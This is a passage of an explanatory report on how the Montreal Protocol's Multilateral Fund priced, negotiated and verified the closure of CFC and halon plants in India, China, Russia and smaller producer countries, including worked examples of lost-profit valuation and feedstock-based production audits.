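Stockpiles were part of the dispute because the treaty counts stored CFCs as consumed in the year a company makes them. India had stored CFCs for inhalers, repairs and later exports, so its factories and repair shops did not necessarily use 2,181 tonnes too much in those two years. The excess suggests that buyers and sellers were preparing for the end of production, and that some Indian CFCs would still be in use after the plants stopped.

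In 2010 the Committee also changed the Indian and Chinese production agreements so that both countries could make pharmaceutical-grade CFCs for export to inhaler makers, if the importing country had an approved essential use. The permission covered 2010, with a review each year. Under the conditions in UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010), the exporting country had to provide the inhaler maker's order and the importing government's approval, along with records of the raw materials used and the CFCs made. The Fund's secretariat would then ask the importing country how much had arrived.

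Making CFCs for inhalers can also yield some that are not pure enough for medicine. The producing country had to keep that amount as low as possible and pay to destroy it. Without this rule, a company could have used a small medical order as an excuse to make ordinary refrigerant. The Committee could treat any excess as a breach and apply the agreement's penalty clause.

### India's halon plants

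India made both of the main halons, halon-1211 and halon-1301, according to India Business & Trade's *Is India ready to implement its grand HPMP Stage-III?*. It made very little compared with China. Developing countries other than China reported a combined 321 ODP tonnes of halon production in 1997, so India made at most that much. That is no more than about 107 tonnes by weight, and less if much of it was the more damaging halon-1301.

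India's halon closure was handled separately from the CFC deal. The UN Development Programme, another of the Fund's implementing agencies, submitted a national halon strategy on India's behalf, and the Committee took note of it in July 1999. At India's request, the Fund's secretariat hired consultants for a technical audit, a study of the plants made before anyone agrees a price. The consultants had finished by November, and the Committee told the World Bank it could start preparing a closure project.

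Even at about 100 tonnes a year, India's halon production mattered because the Fund was already paying China to cut its output. A small Indian producer might have expanded to serve the customers that Chinese companies left behind. The treaty limited this risk by holding India to its low 1995–97 average from 2002, but for a few years before that it set no limit on India's halon production.

The Fund had agreed to end the production of 41,658 ODP tonnes of halons, and plants had stopped all of it by the end of 2007, according to the tables in UNEP's 2008 report. If those tables include the Indian project, India's plants stopped at least two years before the treaty deadline. ACMA confirms only that halon production had ended by January 2010.

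### Mexico, Argentina, Venezuela and North Korea

The other producers were much smaller, and in Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela the Fund dealt with only one company per country. These countries did not have to divide quotas among companies, because the national ceiling was also the company's ceiling. But a government with a single producer has no competing offer to compare with that company's account of its costs, and both gain if the donors pay more.

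Argentina's revised agreement, which the Committee approved in 2007–08, provided $10.6 million for ending 3,030 ODP tonnes of CFC production. That is $3.50 a kilogram, close to the $3.63 in the original Indian deal. The table uses Argentina's price to estimate the cost of closing the other three industries at their earlier levels of output. These estimates show only the rough scale and are not the sums the governments agreed.

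| Country | Company | CFC output, 1997 (ODP tonnes) | Cost of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Quimobásicos | 8,431 | about $30 million (estimate) |
| Venezuela | Produven | 5,663 | about $20 million (estimate) |
| Argentina | FIASA | 3,200 | $10.6 million (agreed) |
| North Korea | state industry | 242 (1996) | under $1 million (estimate) |

These figures fit the Fund's overall spending reasonably well. By November 2008, it had approved $327 million for closing production, excluding halons and certain industrial processes. The original Chinese and Indian deals came to $232 million, which leaves about $95 million for the smaller producers, payments for finishing early, and a few other chemicals. The remainder would be slightly larger if the last Chinese and Indian instalments had not yet been approved.

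As a group, the closures were on schedule. UNEP records that the Fund's projects had ended 80,789 ODP tonnes of CFC production by the end of 2007, a few tonnes more than the approved projects were meant to remove. But China and India account for most of that total, so a small country could have fallen well behind without changing it much.

### Russia

Russia's plants, which kept running after the 1996 deadline for industrialised countries, were large enough to undermine all these agreements. Donors paid for a special closure programme through the World Bank and the Global Environment Facility. It shut nearly 29,000 ODP tonnes of yearly capacity, more than India's entire output.

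The treaty allowed the four Indian companies to make CFCs until 2010, so the Fund was paying them to give up years of legal sales. Russian producers had no such right after 1996, and the donors were paying them to stop production that their government had already promised to end.

Paying Russia was hard to justify as compensation, but it made practical sense. The treaty could not force a factory to close, and cheap Russian CFCs could replace much of what donors were paying other countries not to make. Refusing to pay on principle would have kept the plants open longer and risked wasting the money spent in China and India.

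As an industrialised country, Russia was also supposed to pay into the Multilateral Fund. UNEP reports that in 2010 the Committee was still trying to collect Russia's overdue contributions and invited officials from two Russian ministries to an informal meeting about the debt. A Russian representative replied that the government was considering the matter.

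## How was the price of closure worked out and bargained over?

Closing a CFC plant had no market price, so the Fund worked out each price in stages. Consultants studied the plants, an implementing agency estimated the cost of closure, and a small group from the Executive Committee negotiated a total in private. The full Committee then approved a single figure. For India, that figure was less than half the agency's estimate.

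### From the audit to the Committee

A company seeking compensation knows its own costs and profits far better than its funders do, and it has a reason to exaggerate. The technical audit was meant to narrow that gap in knowledge. Before anyone discussed money, outside consultants recorded which plants a country had, how much they could produce, how much they did produce and at what cost. The Fund's secretariat, rather than the producers or the World Bank, hired the consultants for India's halon plants. The Committee was still using technical audits in 2010, when it issued terms of reference for another one, according to UNEP.

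An audit could easily check how much a plant had produced. A plant that claimed to have made 5,000 tonnes of CFC-12 must have bought enough carbon tetrachloride to make it, and must have sold or stored the product. The profit the same plant would have made in 2006 was harder to establish. Consultants could only give an opinion, because the figure depended on future prices, competitors and how long the equipment would last.

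The agency used the audit to estimate the project's cost. For the large CFC deals the agency was the World Bank, which had some financial interest in a larger deal because it earned a fee on the projects it ran. On India's first payment, the fee was around 8 percent. At that rate, the Bank would have earned about $14 million on the $179 million project it estimated for India, and less than half of that on the $82 million project the Committee approved. This doesn't show that the Bank inflated its estimate.

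Negotiations took place in the Committee's subgroup on the production sector, whose members were much more like buyers and sellers than judges. Three of its six members in 1999 were Brazil, China and India, which together made more than four-fifths of the CFCs produced in Article 5 countries in 1997, according to TEAP. The other three, Canada, Italy and the United States, were countries that would pay.

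A generous price for either China or India would have set a useful precedent for the other, although both were drawing on the same limited Fund. India kept its influence for some time, and was again a member when the Committee reconstituted the subgroup in 2003, with Canada as facilitator (UNEP 2004).

Negotiating in private was reasonable, since companies would not want rivals to see their costs and delegates find it easier to compromise when nobody at home is watching. But it left outsiders with very little to check. UNEP's report to the treaty's members covers the Chinese CFC agreement in one sentence and doesn't give the profit per tonne, plant life or discount rate.

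A single total also meant that the two sides did not have to agree on the reasons for it. India could regard $82 million as partial compensation for a much larger loss, while a donor could regard it as a generous reward for early action. The Committee might have argued for years if it had needed to approve each component. But the single total left no agreed account of the loss against which anyone could later measure how far the payment was too high or too low.

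### What counted as a cost

The Committee was slow to write rules for these deals. In September 1997, according to UNEP, the parties to the treaty noted its progress on guidelines for funding the production sector and asked it to speed up. Two months later, the Committee approved China's halon plan.

The largest eligible cost was lost profit, meaning what a producer would have earned if it had not cut or ended production. The loss is measured in profit rather than sales because a closed plant no longer has to buy raw materials or power. A company that sells $10 million of CFCs a year and spends $8 million making them loses $2 million a year when it stops. Owners could also claim the costs of dismantling equipment and paying severance to workers.

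The Fund paid for only part of what an owner lost. It excluded the share of a company that belonged to foreign owners, since its purpose was to help developing countries, not multinational companies with plants there. It also reduced its support for businesses that depended on exports to industrialised countries. Exports to other developing countries, which mattered a great deal to India, were treated differently. Finally, the Fund deducted what the owner could raise by selling the old equipment for scrap, because this reduced the real loss.

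These deductions could be large. In an invented example, a company loses $10 million in profit, spends $600,000 on dismantling and owes its workers $900,000. It sells the scrap for $500,000, which leaves a net cost of $11 million. If a foreign company owns 30 percent of the business, the eligible cost falls to $7.7 million.

Including severance in the calculation did not guarantee that workers received it, because the government decided how to share out the national total.

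Funding substitutes was a harder problem. In the same 1997 decision, the parties recognised the "equal importance" of funding closures and funding the production of substitutes. Developing countries had a good case for this, because a country that closed its CFC plants without replacing them would have to import refrigerant. But the 1990 list of eligible costs ruled out compensation for plants that the owner replaced with capacity to make substitutes. Without that limit, a company could claim for ten years of lost refrigerant sales and then use a second grant to keep selling refrigerant to the same customers.

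### One plant, several prices

Calculating lost profit requires an assumption about what would have happened without the buyout. This assumption, called the baseline, can change the price more than any figure in the company's accounts.

Take an invented plant that earns $2.5 million a year and has ten years of life left at the start of 2000. The profits lie in the future, and a dollar due later is worth less than a dollar today because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the value today of a profit due in *t* years is:

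value today = profit ÷ 1.10^*t*

The $2.5 million due at the end of the tenth year is worth about $960,000 now. The present values for all ten years add up to $15.4 million.

This is what closing at once would cost if there were no treaty. The treaty did exist, so the table assumes that the plant follows the treaty's timetable exactly and that its profit falls in step with its output.

| Period | Output the treaty allows | Value of profits with no treaty | Value of profits under the treaty | Loss caused by the treaty |
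|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–04 | 100% | $9.5 million | $9.5 million | none |
| 2005–06 | 50% | $2.7 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| 2007–09 | 15% | $3.2 million | $0.5 million | $2.7 million |
| Total | | $15.4 million | $11.3 million | $4.1 million |

(Some figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

If the owner closes the plant immediately, it gives up $11.3 million that it could lawfully have earned under the treaty, or $15.4 million compared with what it would have earned without a treaty. If it winds down on the treaty's timetable, it loses $4.1 million compared with having no treaty, but nothing compared with the treaty baseline, because the law already requires the wind-down. The same plant, with the same accounts, can therefore justify a claim for any of these four amounts.

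The accounting assumptions also matter, though most matter less. Closing at once in a world with no treaty would cost $19.3 million at a discount rate of 5 percent and $10.5 million at 20 percent. The plant's lifetime has a bigger effect on the cost of winding down. If the equipment would have lasted twenty years instead of ten, the loss from following the timetable rises from $4.1 million to $10 million, because the treaty takes away another decade of full production. Producers therefore had an incentive to describe their equipment as well maintained.

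Profit also need not fall in proportion to output, because a plant has to pay for staff and maintenance even when it runs below capacity. If the invented plant has fixed costs of $1.5 million a year, its profit falls from $2.5 million to $500,000 when output halves. It would lose money at 15 percent of its original output and close early, so the loss from winding down is $5.3 million. Scarcity would reduce the loss, to $2.2 million if other plants were also closing and the profit on each tonne doubled from 2005 onward. This was a realistic possibility when China and India were negotiating, because TEAP had forecast a shortage.

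The Fund's own terms favour a baseline of a world without the treaty, because an incremental cost is one that the owner would not bear without the Protocol. China and India could add that they had joined on the understanding that the donors would pay. It would have been odd for the donors to promise money to get their agreement to the timetable, and then cite the timetable as the reason no money was due.

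Donors had reasonable grounds to dispute at least the amount of compensation. By the late 1990s, the treaty had already closed most of the plants in industrialised countries. Without it, those plants would still have been competing for the same export customers, and Chinese and Indian producers would probably have earned less per tonne. Projecting the profits observed then as if there had been no treaty meant compensating producers for the treaty's restrictions while counting extra profits that the treaty had probably brought them.

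### Four years of argument over India

The two sides could be far apart, as they were in India. The table converts the sums Down To Earth reported for each side into dollars per kilogram of India's yearly output, using the 22,588 tonnes that edie gives as the upper limit for 1999.

| Figure | Total | Per kilogram of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| India's request | $250 million | $11.07 |
| World Bank's estimate | $179 million | $7.92 |
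| India's reduced request | $101 million | $4.47 |
| Most that developed countries would offer | $59 million | $2.61 |
| Agreed | $82 million | $3.63 |

Before the last round, India lowered its request from $250 million to $101 million, well below what the World Bank thought the closures would cost. The donors were then offering $59 million. The two sides settled on $82 million, which was $2 million above the midpoint of their positions.

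India originally requested 4.2 times what the donors offered, but the two sides need not have disagreed much about the facts. For the invented plant, closing at once in a world without a treaty costs 3.8 times as much as winding down on the treaty's timetable. Two delegations could therefore have accepted the same audit and the same profit per tonne and still been almost as far apart as India and the donors were.

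The date of the final bargain is less clear than its size. UNEP dates it to 1 October, while Down To Earth places it at the Beijing meeting in November. A short item from Business Standard (1999), dated 5 June, already described the sum as "finally" settled at 360 crore rupees, or $82 million. UNEP's date is the most likely to be right because it comes from the official record. If so, the offers of $101 million and $59 million were probably made in the subgroup before October, and the Beijing meeting changed little.

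Because India was paid in instalments, the deal was worth less than its headline total, about $57.5 million in 1999 at a 10 percent discount rate. That is about a third of the World Bank's $179 million estimate, a fair comparison if the Bank had also discounted future profits. If the Bank had added up the profits without discounting them, the fair comparison is with the headline total, which was nearly half of the estimate.

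### China's price and the cost per tonne

There are fewer figures to compare for the Chinese negotiation. UNEP gives the $150 million total but no opening request, auditors' estimate or donor offer. The World Bank does mention that making ozone-depleting chemicals in China had been growing more profitable, which would have strengthened China's claim.

Indian commentators compared India's deal with China's as soon as it was announced. Down To Earth reported that analysts saw even $82 million as a gain, because India produced less than half as much as China but received more than half as much money. On TEAP's figures for 1997, China received $2.98 per kilogram of annual output and India $3.47. On average output for 1995–97, India received $3.63 and China $3.19, if China's average was 47,000 tonnes. India's price per kilogram was about 15 percent higher on both measures.

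India received $11.5 million more than it would have at China's price per kilogram. The extra money may have paid for a wider commitment rather than reflecting harder bargaining, because India's deal also covered its HCFC capacity and a technical assistance programme, while China's covered only CFC capacity.

The fair price also depends on the type of plant. A swing plant can make either CFCs or HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, with the same equipment. An owner who switches it from CFCs to HCFC-22 loses only the difference between the two profits, while the owner of a plant that can make only CFCs loses the whole profit. A fair price per tonne might therefore be several times higher in one country than in another, even if both close the same number of tonnes.

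A national average also hides the differences between companies. China chose the cheapest offers first in its yearly bidding, so the average price per tonne bought so far would usually be lower than the price of the next tonne. A budget for closing the rest of the industry based on an early average would probably have been too small.

The price comparison also depends on the unit. China's halon plan works out at $1.50 per ODP-weighted kilogram of 1997 output, half the price of the CFC deal. By actual weight, it was $5.07 a kilogram, well above the CFC price. Some of the halon money went to companies that used halons, so neither halon figure is purely a price for production.

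All these prices are based on a single year's output, although closing a plant prevents many years of production. India's plants would have made roughly 226,000 tonnes between 2000 and 2009 if they had kept running at the 1999 level. The treaty's timetable allowed about 146,000. If the $82 million prevented the full difference of 80,000 tonnes, the cost was about $1 per kilogram. If the plants would otherwise have run until 2020, the cost falls to about 27 cents. But if India would have followed the timetable without payment, the money prevented only the small amount by which Indian output stayed below the treaty's limits, and the cost per kilogram was far higher.

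With those cautions, closing producers still looks fairly cheap next to the Fund's other work. UNEP's figures for projects approved in 1999 come to $7.47 per ODP kilogram for foam factories and $12.24 for refrigeration. Aerosol projects, at $3.33, cost about the same as the production deals. The Fund could not just choose the cheaper kind of project, because it was paying both the producers and the users of the same chemicals. The tonne of CFC-11 that a factory stopped buying was often the same tonne that a plant stopped making, so the full cost of removing it was closer to the sum of the two prices.

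### What decided the figure?

The $82 million may have been a fair estimate of what India's producers would lose. A rough test is to calculate the profit per kilogram at which their losses would equal that sum, spread over the agreed payment schedule. For plants with ten years left, the profit would have to be about 41 cents if they all closed at once in a world with no treaty. If the companies were instead winding down on the treaty's timetable, it would have to be $1.57, which seems high for a bulk chemical during a worldwide glut. With twenty years of plant life, the $1.57 falls to 64 cents.

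So the price could have been fair, but only under some of the possible assumptions, and changing the profit figure could make the same method produce almost any other number in the negotiation. The World Bank's estimate of $179 million is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, and it did not settle the price. Either it was a sound measure of the loss and India accepted less than half of what its companies were owed, or it was a poor guide to the real cost.

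The Fund's budget is a more promising explanation. The Committee had planned to spend $169.4 million in 1999 but approved about 9 percent more, and the first payments to China and India made up nearly a fifth of the approvals. Donors were looking for ways to do more with the money. Kelly notes that the Fund can pay agreed costs as grants or on concessional terms. The United States presented a paper on concessional lending, or loans on below-market terms, at the same March meeting where the Committee approved China's $150 million.

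The donors also negotiated with India before they knew how much the Fund would have for the next three years. Governments settled that at the treaty meeting in Beijing, a few days after the Committee approved India's deal. The edie news item *The agreed package, based on EU proposal, for further ODS controls includes* puts the total at a little under $480 million and reports that several developed countries had first offered $300 million.

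India was due $28 million over those three years. If China received the rest of its money in equal yearly amounts, the two deals together would take about $71 million, or 15 percent of the new budget. At the World Bank's price for India, paid on the same schedule, they would have taken about 22 percent. The donors could have afforded that, though other countries' projects would have suffered. If the Fund had had only $300 million, the two deals would have taken more than a third of it at that price. The lack of money therefore gave the donors a good reason to resist a high price, but it does not explain why they stopped at $82 million rather than $70 million or $95 million. It better explains the ten-year payment schedule, because spreading the payments let the Committee agree to a total it could not have paid at once.

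Other developing countries also had a stake in this. The Committee's members in 1999 included Algeria, the Bahamas, Burkina Faso and Uganda, and money paid to Indian chemical companies could not be spent on refrigerator factories or customs training elsewhere. These members might have supported India's right to compensation but still preferred a modest amount.

In this kind of negotiation, the price should fall between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay, and both limits depend on what each side could expect if the talks failed. India's producers could keep selling CFCs for several years under the treaty, and its government could argue that it was excused from the later cuts if donors didn't cover its costs. The donors had promised China $150 million to close its plants, so they had more to lose if India kept producing and exporting CFCs while China was closing.

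The final sum was so close to the middle of the last two offers that it looks much more like a compromise than the result of a calculation. The Chinese deal probably also helped, because it gave both sides a recent price that neither could easily dismiss. At China's price per kilogram, India would have received about $70.5 million, which was $11.5 million more than the donors' offer of $59 million. India would have found that offer hard to accept from a Committee that had just paid its neighbour more per kilogram.

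But the midpoint of two offers can differ from the midpoint of what the two sides would have accepted, because negotiators who expect to split the difference have a reason to ask for too much or offer too little. India might have settled for $65 million, or the donors might have paid $120 million, and a final price of $82 million is consistent with both.

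## How did inspectors check that production had stopped?

Inspectors had to check that a country's yearly output of CFCs and halons stayed under its ceiling, that closed plants could not restart, and that no new producers had replaced them. Company records are useful evidence of output, and a visit can show whether a reactor has been dismantled, but neither helps much in finding unreported factories.

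### Who did the checking

Each country's implementing agency ran the checks. According to TEAP (2019), a report on unexplained emissions of CFC-11, the agency usually had to arrange independent audits of the plants, make its own supervision visits, and confirm both the year's output and the dismantling to the Executive Committee. The World Bank did this for China, India, Argentina and Venezuela. UNIDO did it for Mexico, North Korea and Romania, which reached its own agreement in 2005. The World Bank's *India* (2001) describes the Indian closure project's production quotas, reporting system, independent audit and supervision missions by Bank staff.

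Governments that receive the Fund's money also send in detailed data every year along with progress reports, according to UNEP. The audits gave the Committee figures checked by someone outside the government.

The Bank's fee also complicated the audits. The Bank ran the audits that decided whether a country received its next instalment, and its fee came with each instalment. A finding that China or India had produced too much would have delayed the Bank's income and reflected badly on a project it had helped design. This does not show that its auditors were lenient, but the Fund's secretariat could have hired the yearly auditors instead, as it had hired the consultants for India's halon audit.

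A common format reduced the risk somewhat, because using the same form for every audit made it harder for auditors to leave out an awkward figure and helped the Committee compare one year with the next. The Multilateral Fund has guidelines and a standard format for verifying that production has ended, and still lists an updated version among its project guides.

### Output, sales and stocks

An audit of a chemical plant usually starts with the production log, where operators record what they make each day. The auditor can test the log against the warehouse and the sales records, because a product that left the plant must have come from somewhere:

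production = sales + closing stock − opening stock

Suppose a company starts the year with 300 tonnes of CFC-11, sells 4,100 tonnes and ends with 200. It must have made 4,000 tonnes. If its log shows only 3,600, it has to explain the other 400. Suppliers usually ship CFC-11 in drums holding about 300 kilograms, so 400 tonnes would fill more than 1,300 drums, which the company would have had to buy, fill and ship.

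This test detects only inconsistent records. If a company leaves both the production and the sale out of its books, the books still balance and the test misses the production.

Stocks became more important near the end, when companies could still sell CFCs they were no longer allowed to make. India's agreement to stop production early shows how an auditor could account for them. According to TEAP, India could make no more than 690 tonnes in 2008, mainly for inhalers, and had to stop on 1 August. It could sell up to 825 tonnes to inhaler makers over 2008 and 2009, with the extra 135 tonnes coming from reprocessed stock. It also had to export 1,228 tonnes by the end of 2009 and could not import any newly made CFCs. If the auditors knew the companies' starting stocks, any sales beyond those stocks plus the 690 tonnes would point to hidden production.

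(These terms also suggest that the 690 tonnes UNEP listed for the early finish was the output India was still allowed, and not the amount it avoided. If so, dividing the Fund's payment by 690 tonnes does not give the cost of each tonne prevented.)

A producer might explain suspicious sales by saying that they came from old stock. TEAP's figures give an auditor good reason to doubt this if the stock is said to be more than a few years old. Storing CFC-11 in drums costs about $700 a tonne each year, and TEAP found it advertised at $2.20 a kilogram, or $2,200 a tonne, so storage would cost more than the selling price after a little more than three years. Large tanks cost only about $200 a tonne each year, but they are much harder to hide.

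Supervision in China went beyond a yearly visit. In an agreement the Committee approved in 2004, China promised to continue on-site monitoring of CFC production until 2010 and to review production and sales records at its halon-1301 plants every quarter.

### Checking the raw materials

A company can falsify its own log, but it usually buys its raw materials from other companies, which keep their own books. Manufacturers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride (CTC) and hydrogen fluoride, and the chemistry fixes the minimum amount of each. They feed both into a heated, pressurised reactor with an antimony catalyst, where a fluorine atom replaces one of the four chlorine atoms in CTC:

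CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.12 tonnes of CTC and 0.15 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, based on the weights of the molecules. Plants need more because some material leaks or turns into waste. TEAP gives normal ranges of 1.14 to 1.25 tonnes of CTC and 0.16 to 0.18 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride.

A hypothetical plant reports producing 4,000 tonnes of CFC-11 but used 6,000 tonnes of CTC. The table shows how much of that CTC the reported output would have required.

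| Assumed losses | CTC needed per tonne of CFC-11 | CTC needed for 4,000 tonnes | CTC left to explain | CFC-11 it could have made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 4,480 | 1,520 | 1,360 |
| Low | 1.14 | 4,560 | 1,440 | 1,260 |
| High | 1.25 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Even after allowing for the highest normal losses, 1,000 tonnes of the plant's CTC are unaccounted for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as CTC still in storage, so an auditor has to check the tanks before calculating how much the plant used.

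Hydrogen fluoride consumption helps show where the CTC went. If the company sold or spilled the 1,520 tonnes, it would have needed no extra hydrogen fluoride. Turning the CTC into CFC-11 would have taken about 200 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride. Turning it into CFC-12, in which fluorine replaces two of the chlorine atoms, would have taken nearly 400 tonnes and produced about 1,200 tonnes of CFC-12. This difference is useful because the same equipment normally makes both CFCs at once, and operators can change the proportions.

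The test is much worse at catching small amounts of cheating. An efficient plant could make 4,000 tonnes of CFC-11 with 4,560 tonnes of CTC, but tell the auditor that it used 5,000 because its losses were high. The remaining 440 tonnes would make another 386 tonnes of CFC-11, almost 10 percent of its reported output. An auditor could reduce this margin by comparing the plant's efficiency with its past performance, since a sudden drop just as its quota tightens deserves a closer look.

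TEAP gives Argentina's verified output as 3,015 tonnes in 2002, 3,018 in 2003 and 3,016 in 2004. Output this steady suggests that the company was producing right up to a limit. But a 10 percent uncertainty in estimates based on raw materials would be about 300 tonnes, so the auditors would have had to rely on the logs and sales records to confirm such precise totals.

China's agreement also set a national limit on the CTC that companies could use to make CFCs. In 2006 they could use 21,276 ODP tonnes of CTC to make up to 13,500 ODP tonnes of CFCs. CTC has an ozone-depleting potential of 1.1, so the limit was about 19,300 tonnes by weight, or 1.43 tonnes for each tonne of CFCs. Making a tonne of an even mix of CFC-11 and CFC-12 takes about 1.2 tonnes of CTC before losses. At the losses TEAP considers normal, Chinese plants could have exceeded their CFC ceiling by roughly 1,000 to 2,500 tonnes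 while staying within the CTC limit. Older plants may have needed some of that margin, but it made the national limit a weak check unless auditors also examined each plant.

Purchase records can also be incomplete. A chemical complex that makes its own CTC can pipe it directly to the CFC plant, so there is no invoice from an outside supplier, and the auditor has to check the CTC plant as well. Another problem is that the treaty does not restrict the supply of hydrogen fluoride, so a company can more easily buy extra.

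### Making a closed plant unusable

Proving that a plant had closed was simpler than measuring its output, if the owner destroyed the right equipment. TEAP lists this equipment as the reactor, the distillation towers that separate the products, the tanks for finished CFCs, and the control and monitoring equipment. The agency had to verify that the owner had dismantled these parts, made them unusable for ozone-depleting chemicals and disposed of them.

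A company could reassemble a plant's reactor, columns and compressors elsewhere, so dismantling the plant was not enough. Cutting up the reactor is much better evidence, because a cut vessel cannot hold the pressure the process needs. Photographs or video can record the cutting, but they do not by themselves prove whose reactor it was. For that, the auditor needs a serial number or an equipment list made while the plant was still running, and the technical audit before the deal was a good opportunity to make one.

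In China, inspectors verified that the main production equipment had been dismantled under the 1999 plan at 14 CFC plants with a combined capacity of about 22,600 tonnes a year. The largest line, at Shandong Dongyue Chemical, could make 5,000 tonnes of CFC-12. Eight of the plants could make about 1,000 tonnes or less. Small plants add a good deal to the cost of inspection because an auditor has to visit each one and examine the same kinds of equipment, however little it produced.

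Inspectors also went back after some closures. The World Bank checked Argentina's plant in 2008 and 2009 and confirmed that it was still not making CFCs. It did the same in Venezuela for 2008, and in 2010 it reported to the Committee again, on its 2009 checks. In China, the Committee decided in 2008 that monitoring could continue after the agreement ended, using money left in the project. These later checks were valuable because a company has the strongest reason to restart when legal supplies have run out and the price has risen.

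The records of closure may still have been less complete than these terms suggest. When TEAP investigated the unexplained CFC-11 emissions in 2019, it had to ask governments for information that the original checks should have provided. It requested more evidence that owners had shut and dismantled their plants, and asked how much CFC-11 companies had held when production stopped.

### Plants that could switch back

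Destroying a swing plant would also have stopped it making HCFC-22, which was still legal. TEAP explains that workers switch such a plant from HCFC-22 to CFCs by emptying out the chemicals, including the catalyst, and restarting with CTC instead of chloroform. The change takes about a week, and plants that make both products typically do it once or twice a year, during maintenance.

TEAP estimates that a plant able to make 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year could make between 20,000 and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11, depending on its equipment. The upper figure is about the same as China's entire CFC output in 1997.

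China and India agreed to list their HCFC plants every year and make sure that none went back to CFCs. The donors had to accept continued monitoring of these plants instead of their destruction. India's agreement gave the country 18 months to make a plant unusable after it stopped producing "CFCs and HCFCs", so a plant that had stopped making CFCs but still made HCFC-22 would not yet have faced that deadline.

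Argentina's early-closure terms may reflect the same compromise. The passage TEAP quotes requires destroying the control and monitoring equipment but doesn't mention the reactor or the towers. TEAP also lists Argentina among the countries with spare capacity at HCFC-22 plants, which could explain why the reactor was left out.

An ordinary visit to a swing plant is weak evidence that CFC production has stopped, because it shows only what the plant is making that day. CTC is better evidence, since a plant that makes only HCFC-22 has no use for it. Hydrogen fluoride is of little help. Making 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 takes nearly 14,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, so the 200 tonnes needed for the hidden CFC-11 in the earlier example would add less than 2 percent, which an auditor could easily mistake for normal losses.

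But these sites sometimes have a legitimate reason to hold CTC. By 2019, six of China's largest CTC producers also made HCFC-22 or similar chemicals as part of the same business, according to TEAP. At an integrated site, the auditor had to trace the CTC through every process that could legally use it.

### Paying after the checks

As in China's halon plan, the Committee could withhold or reduce an instalment if a country missed its production target. The agreements also let it do so if a country failed to dismantle a plant. North Korea's agreement tied payment to closure most directly.

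| North Korean production | Planned closure | Planned verification |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-113 | May 2001 | August 2001 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | May 2001 | August 2001 |
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 2003 | 2003 |
| CTC | 2005 | 2005 |

The Fund would pay North Korea for each closure only after inspectors had confirmed that production had ended and the equipment had been dismantled. The first two closures were due before the Committee approved the agreement in 2002, and a consulting firm verified them during the technical audit. UNIDO then had to confirm the result. North Korea therefore carried the risk that the donors would refuse to pay. The plan also removed the country's own source of CTC, which would have made it harder to restart CFC production.

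China and India received money throughout their closures, so payments could end before a plant was dismantled. If an Indian plant that made only CFCs stopped on 1 August 2008, the 18 months allowed for dismantling ran until February 2010, but the last payments in the original Indian deal were due by the end of 2009. Unless the Committee withheld some of the money, the donors could have paid in full before they knew whether the plant was unusable.

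Mexico's terms handled overproduction differently, by limiting total output from 2003 to 2005 to 22,000 tonnes, as well as each year's output. Production then had to stop. If auditors found an unreported 500 tonnes from 2003, they could subtract it from what the company was still allowed to make, so the Committee could correct the excess without deciding how much money it was worth.

A deduction for each excess tonne can be fairer than stopping a whole instalment, because the penalty matches the size of the breach. But the company responsible has to bear it. In a hypothetical case, one of four companies secretly makes 1,000 tonnes and earns 50 cents a kilogram in profit, or $500,000. The Fund finds out and deducts $1 a kilogram, so the country loses $1 million. The company loses $500,000 overall if the government makes it pay the full amount. But if the government spreads the loss among the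 companies and the offender's share is 30 percent, it pays $300,000 and keeps $200,000 of its profit.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. If auditors find only half of such cases, a deduction of $1 a kilogram only cancels the expected profit, even when the offender pays all of it. If the offender shares the loss with others, the deduction would have to exceed $3.33 a kilogram to make the offence unprofitable on average, which is almost as much as India's closure price.

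National penalties could deter illegal production more effectively because they fell on the company. China promised to introduce a regulation by December 2008 allowing the government to confiscate the proceeds of illegal production and fine the producer several times their value. It also promised to add prison terms to its air pollution law by December 2009. These were serious penalties, but the first was due seventeen months after Chinese plants had stopped ordinary CFC production. By then, anyone still making CFCs illegally already had few legal competitors.

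TEAP's country-by-country account of the agreements mentions no instalment withheld from a producing country. The closest case is India's excess CFC consumption in 2006 and 2007, for which the Committee calculated a penalty in 2008. The lack of withheld instalments could mean that the threat worked and countries met their targets, that auditors missed small breaches, or that the Committee preferred to settle problems quietly. The Committee was also still working out its approach in 2009, when UNEP records that it had contact groups discussing penalty clauses and the link between a project's progress and its instalments.

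### Factories nobody had declared

The auditors' job was to check the plants covered by the agreements. Secret production elsewhere would still have broken a government's promise to end all CFC production, but the duties TEAP lists for the agencies did not include searching for it. Visiting consultants would also have struggled to find it, since they had no list of other factories to visit and no power to enter them.

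An illegal plant could look quite different from the ones inspectors knew. TEAP considers it possible to make nearly pure CFC-11 in a very small plant, one batch at a time, with minimal equipment. The product would be low-grade but good enough for making foam. Someone could build such a plant even if every declared reactor had been destroyed.

Tracking CTC from its source is a more promising way to find an illegal CFC plant. TEAP regards CTC supplies as a good indicator of whether illegal CFC-11 production is likely, and where. In 2019 China had 17 producers of chloromethanes, industrial chemicals whose manufacture unavoidably yields some CTC. They had to show that the CTC had been burned or used as a raw material. Inspectors can monitor 17 producers more easily than every building that might contain a small CFC plant, and they could investigate any CTC sale to an unfamiliar buyer.

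A national account of CTC still has to be very accurate. Chinese chloromethane plants made about 123,000 tonnes of CTC in 2017, so an error of 1 percent would be 1,230 tonnes, enough to make about 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Producers can also change the share of CTC in their output. It is normally about 5 percent, but TEAP assumes that they could raise it to 15 percent. An inspector therefore can't calculate how much CTC a plant made from the plant's size.

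After scientists detected illegal CFC-11 in the atmosphere, the Committee spent considerable time reviewing its monitoring and verification, according to UNEP. Air measurements can detect emissions from an unlisted factory, but only if a station is close enough to trace them to a region. UNEP was still assessing possible sites for more stations in 2025.

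## Did the closures last?

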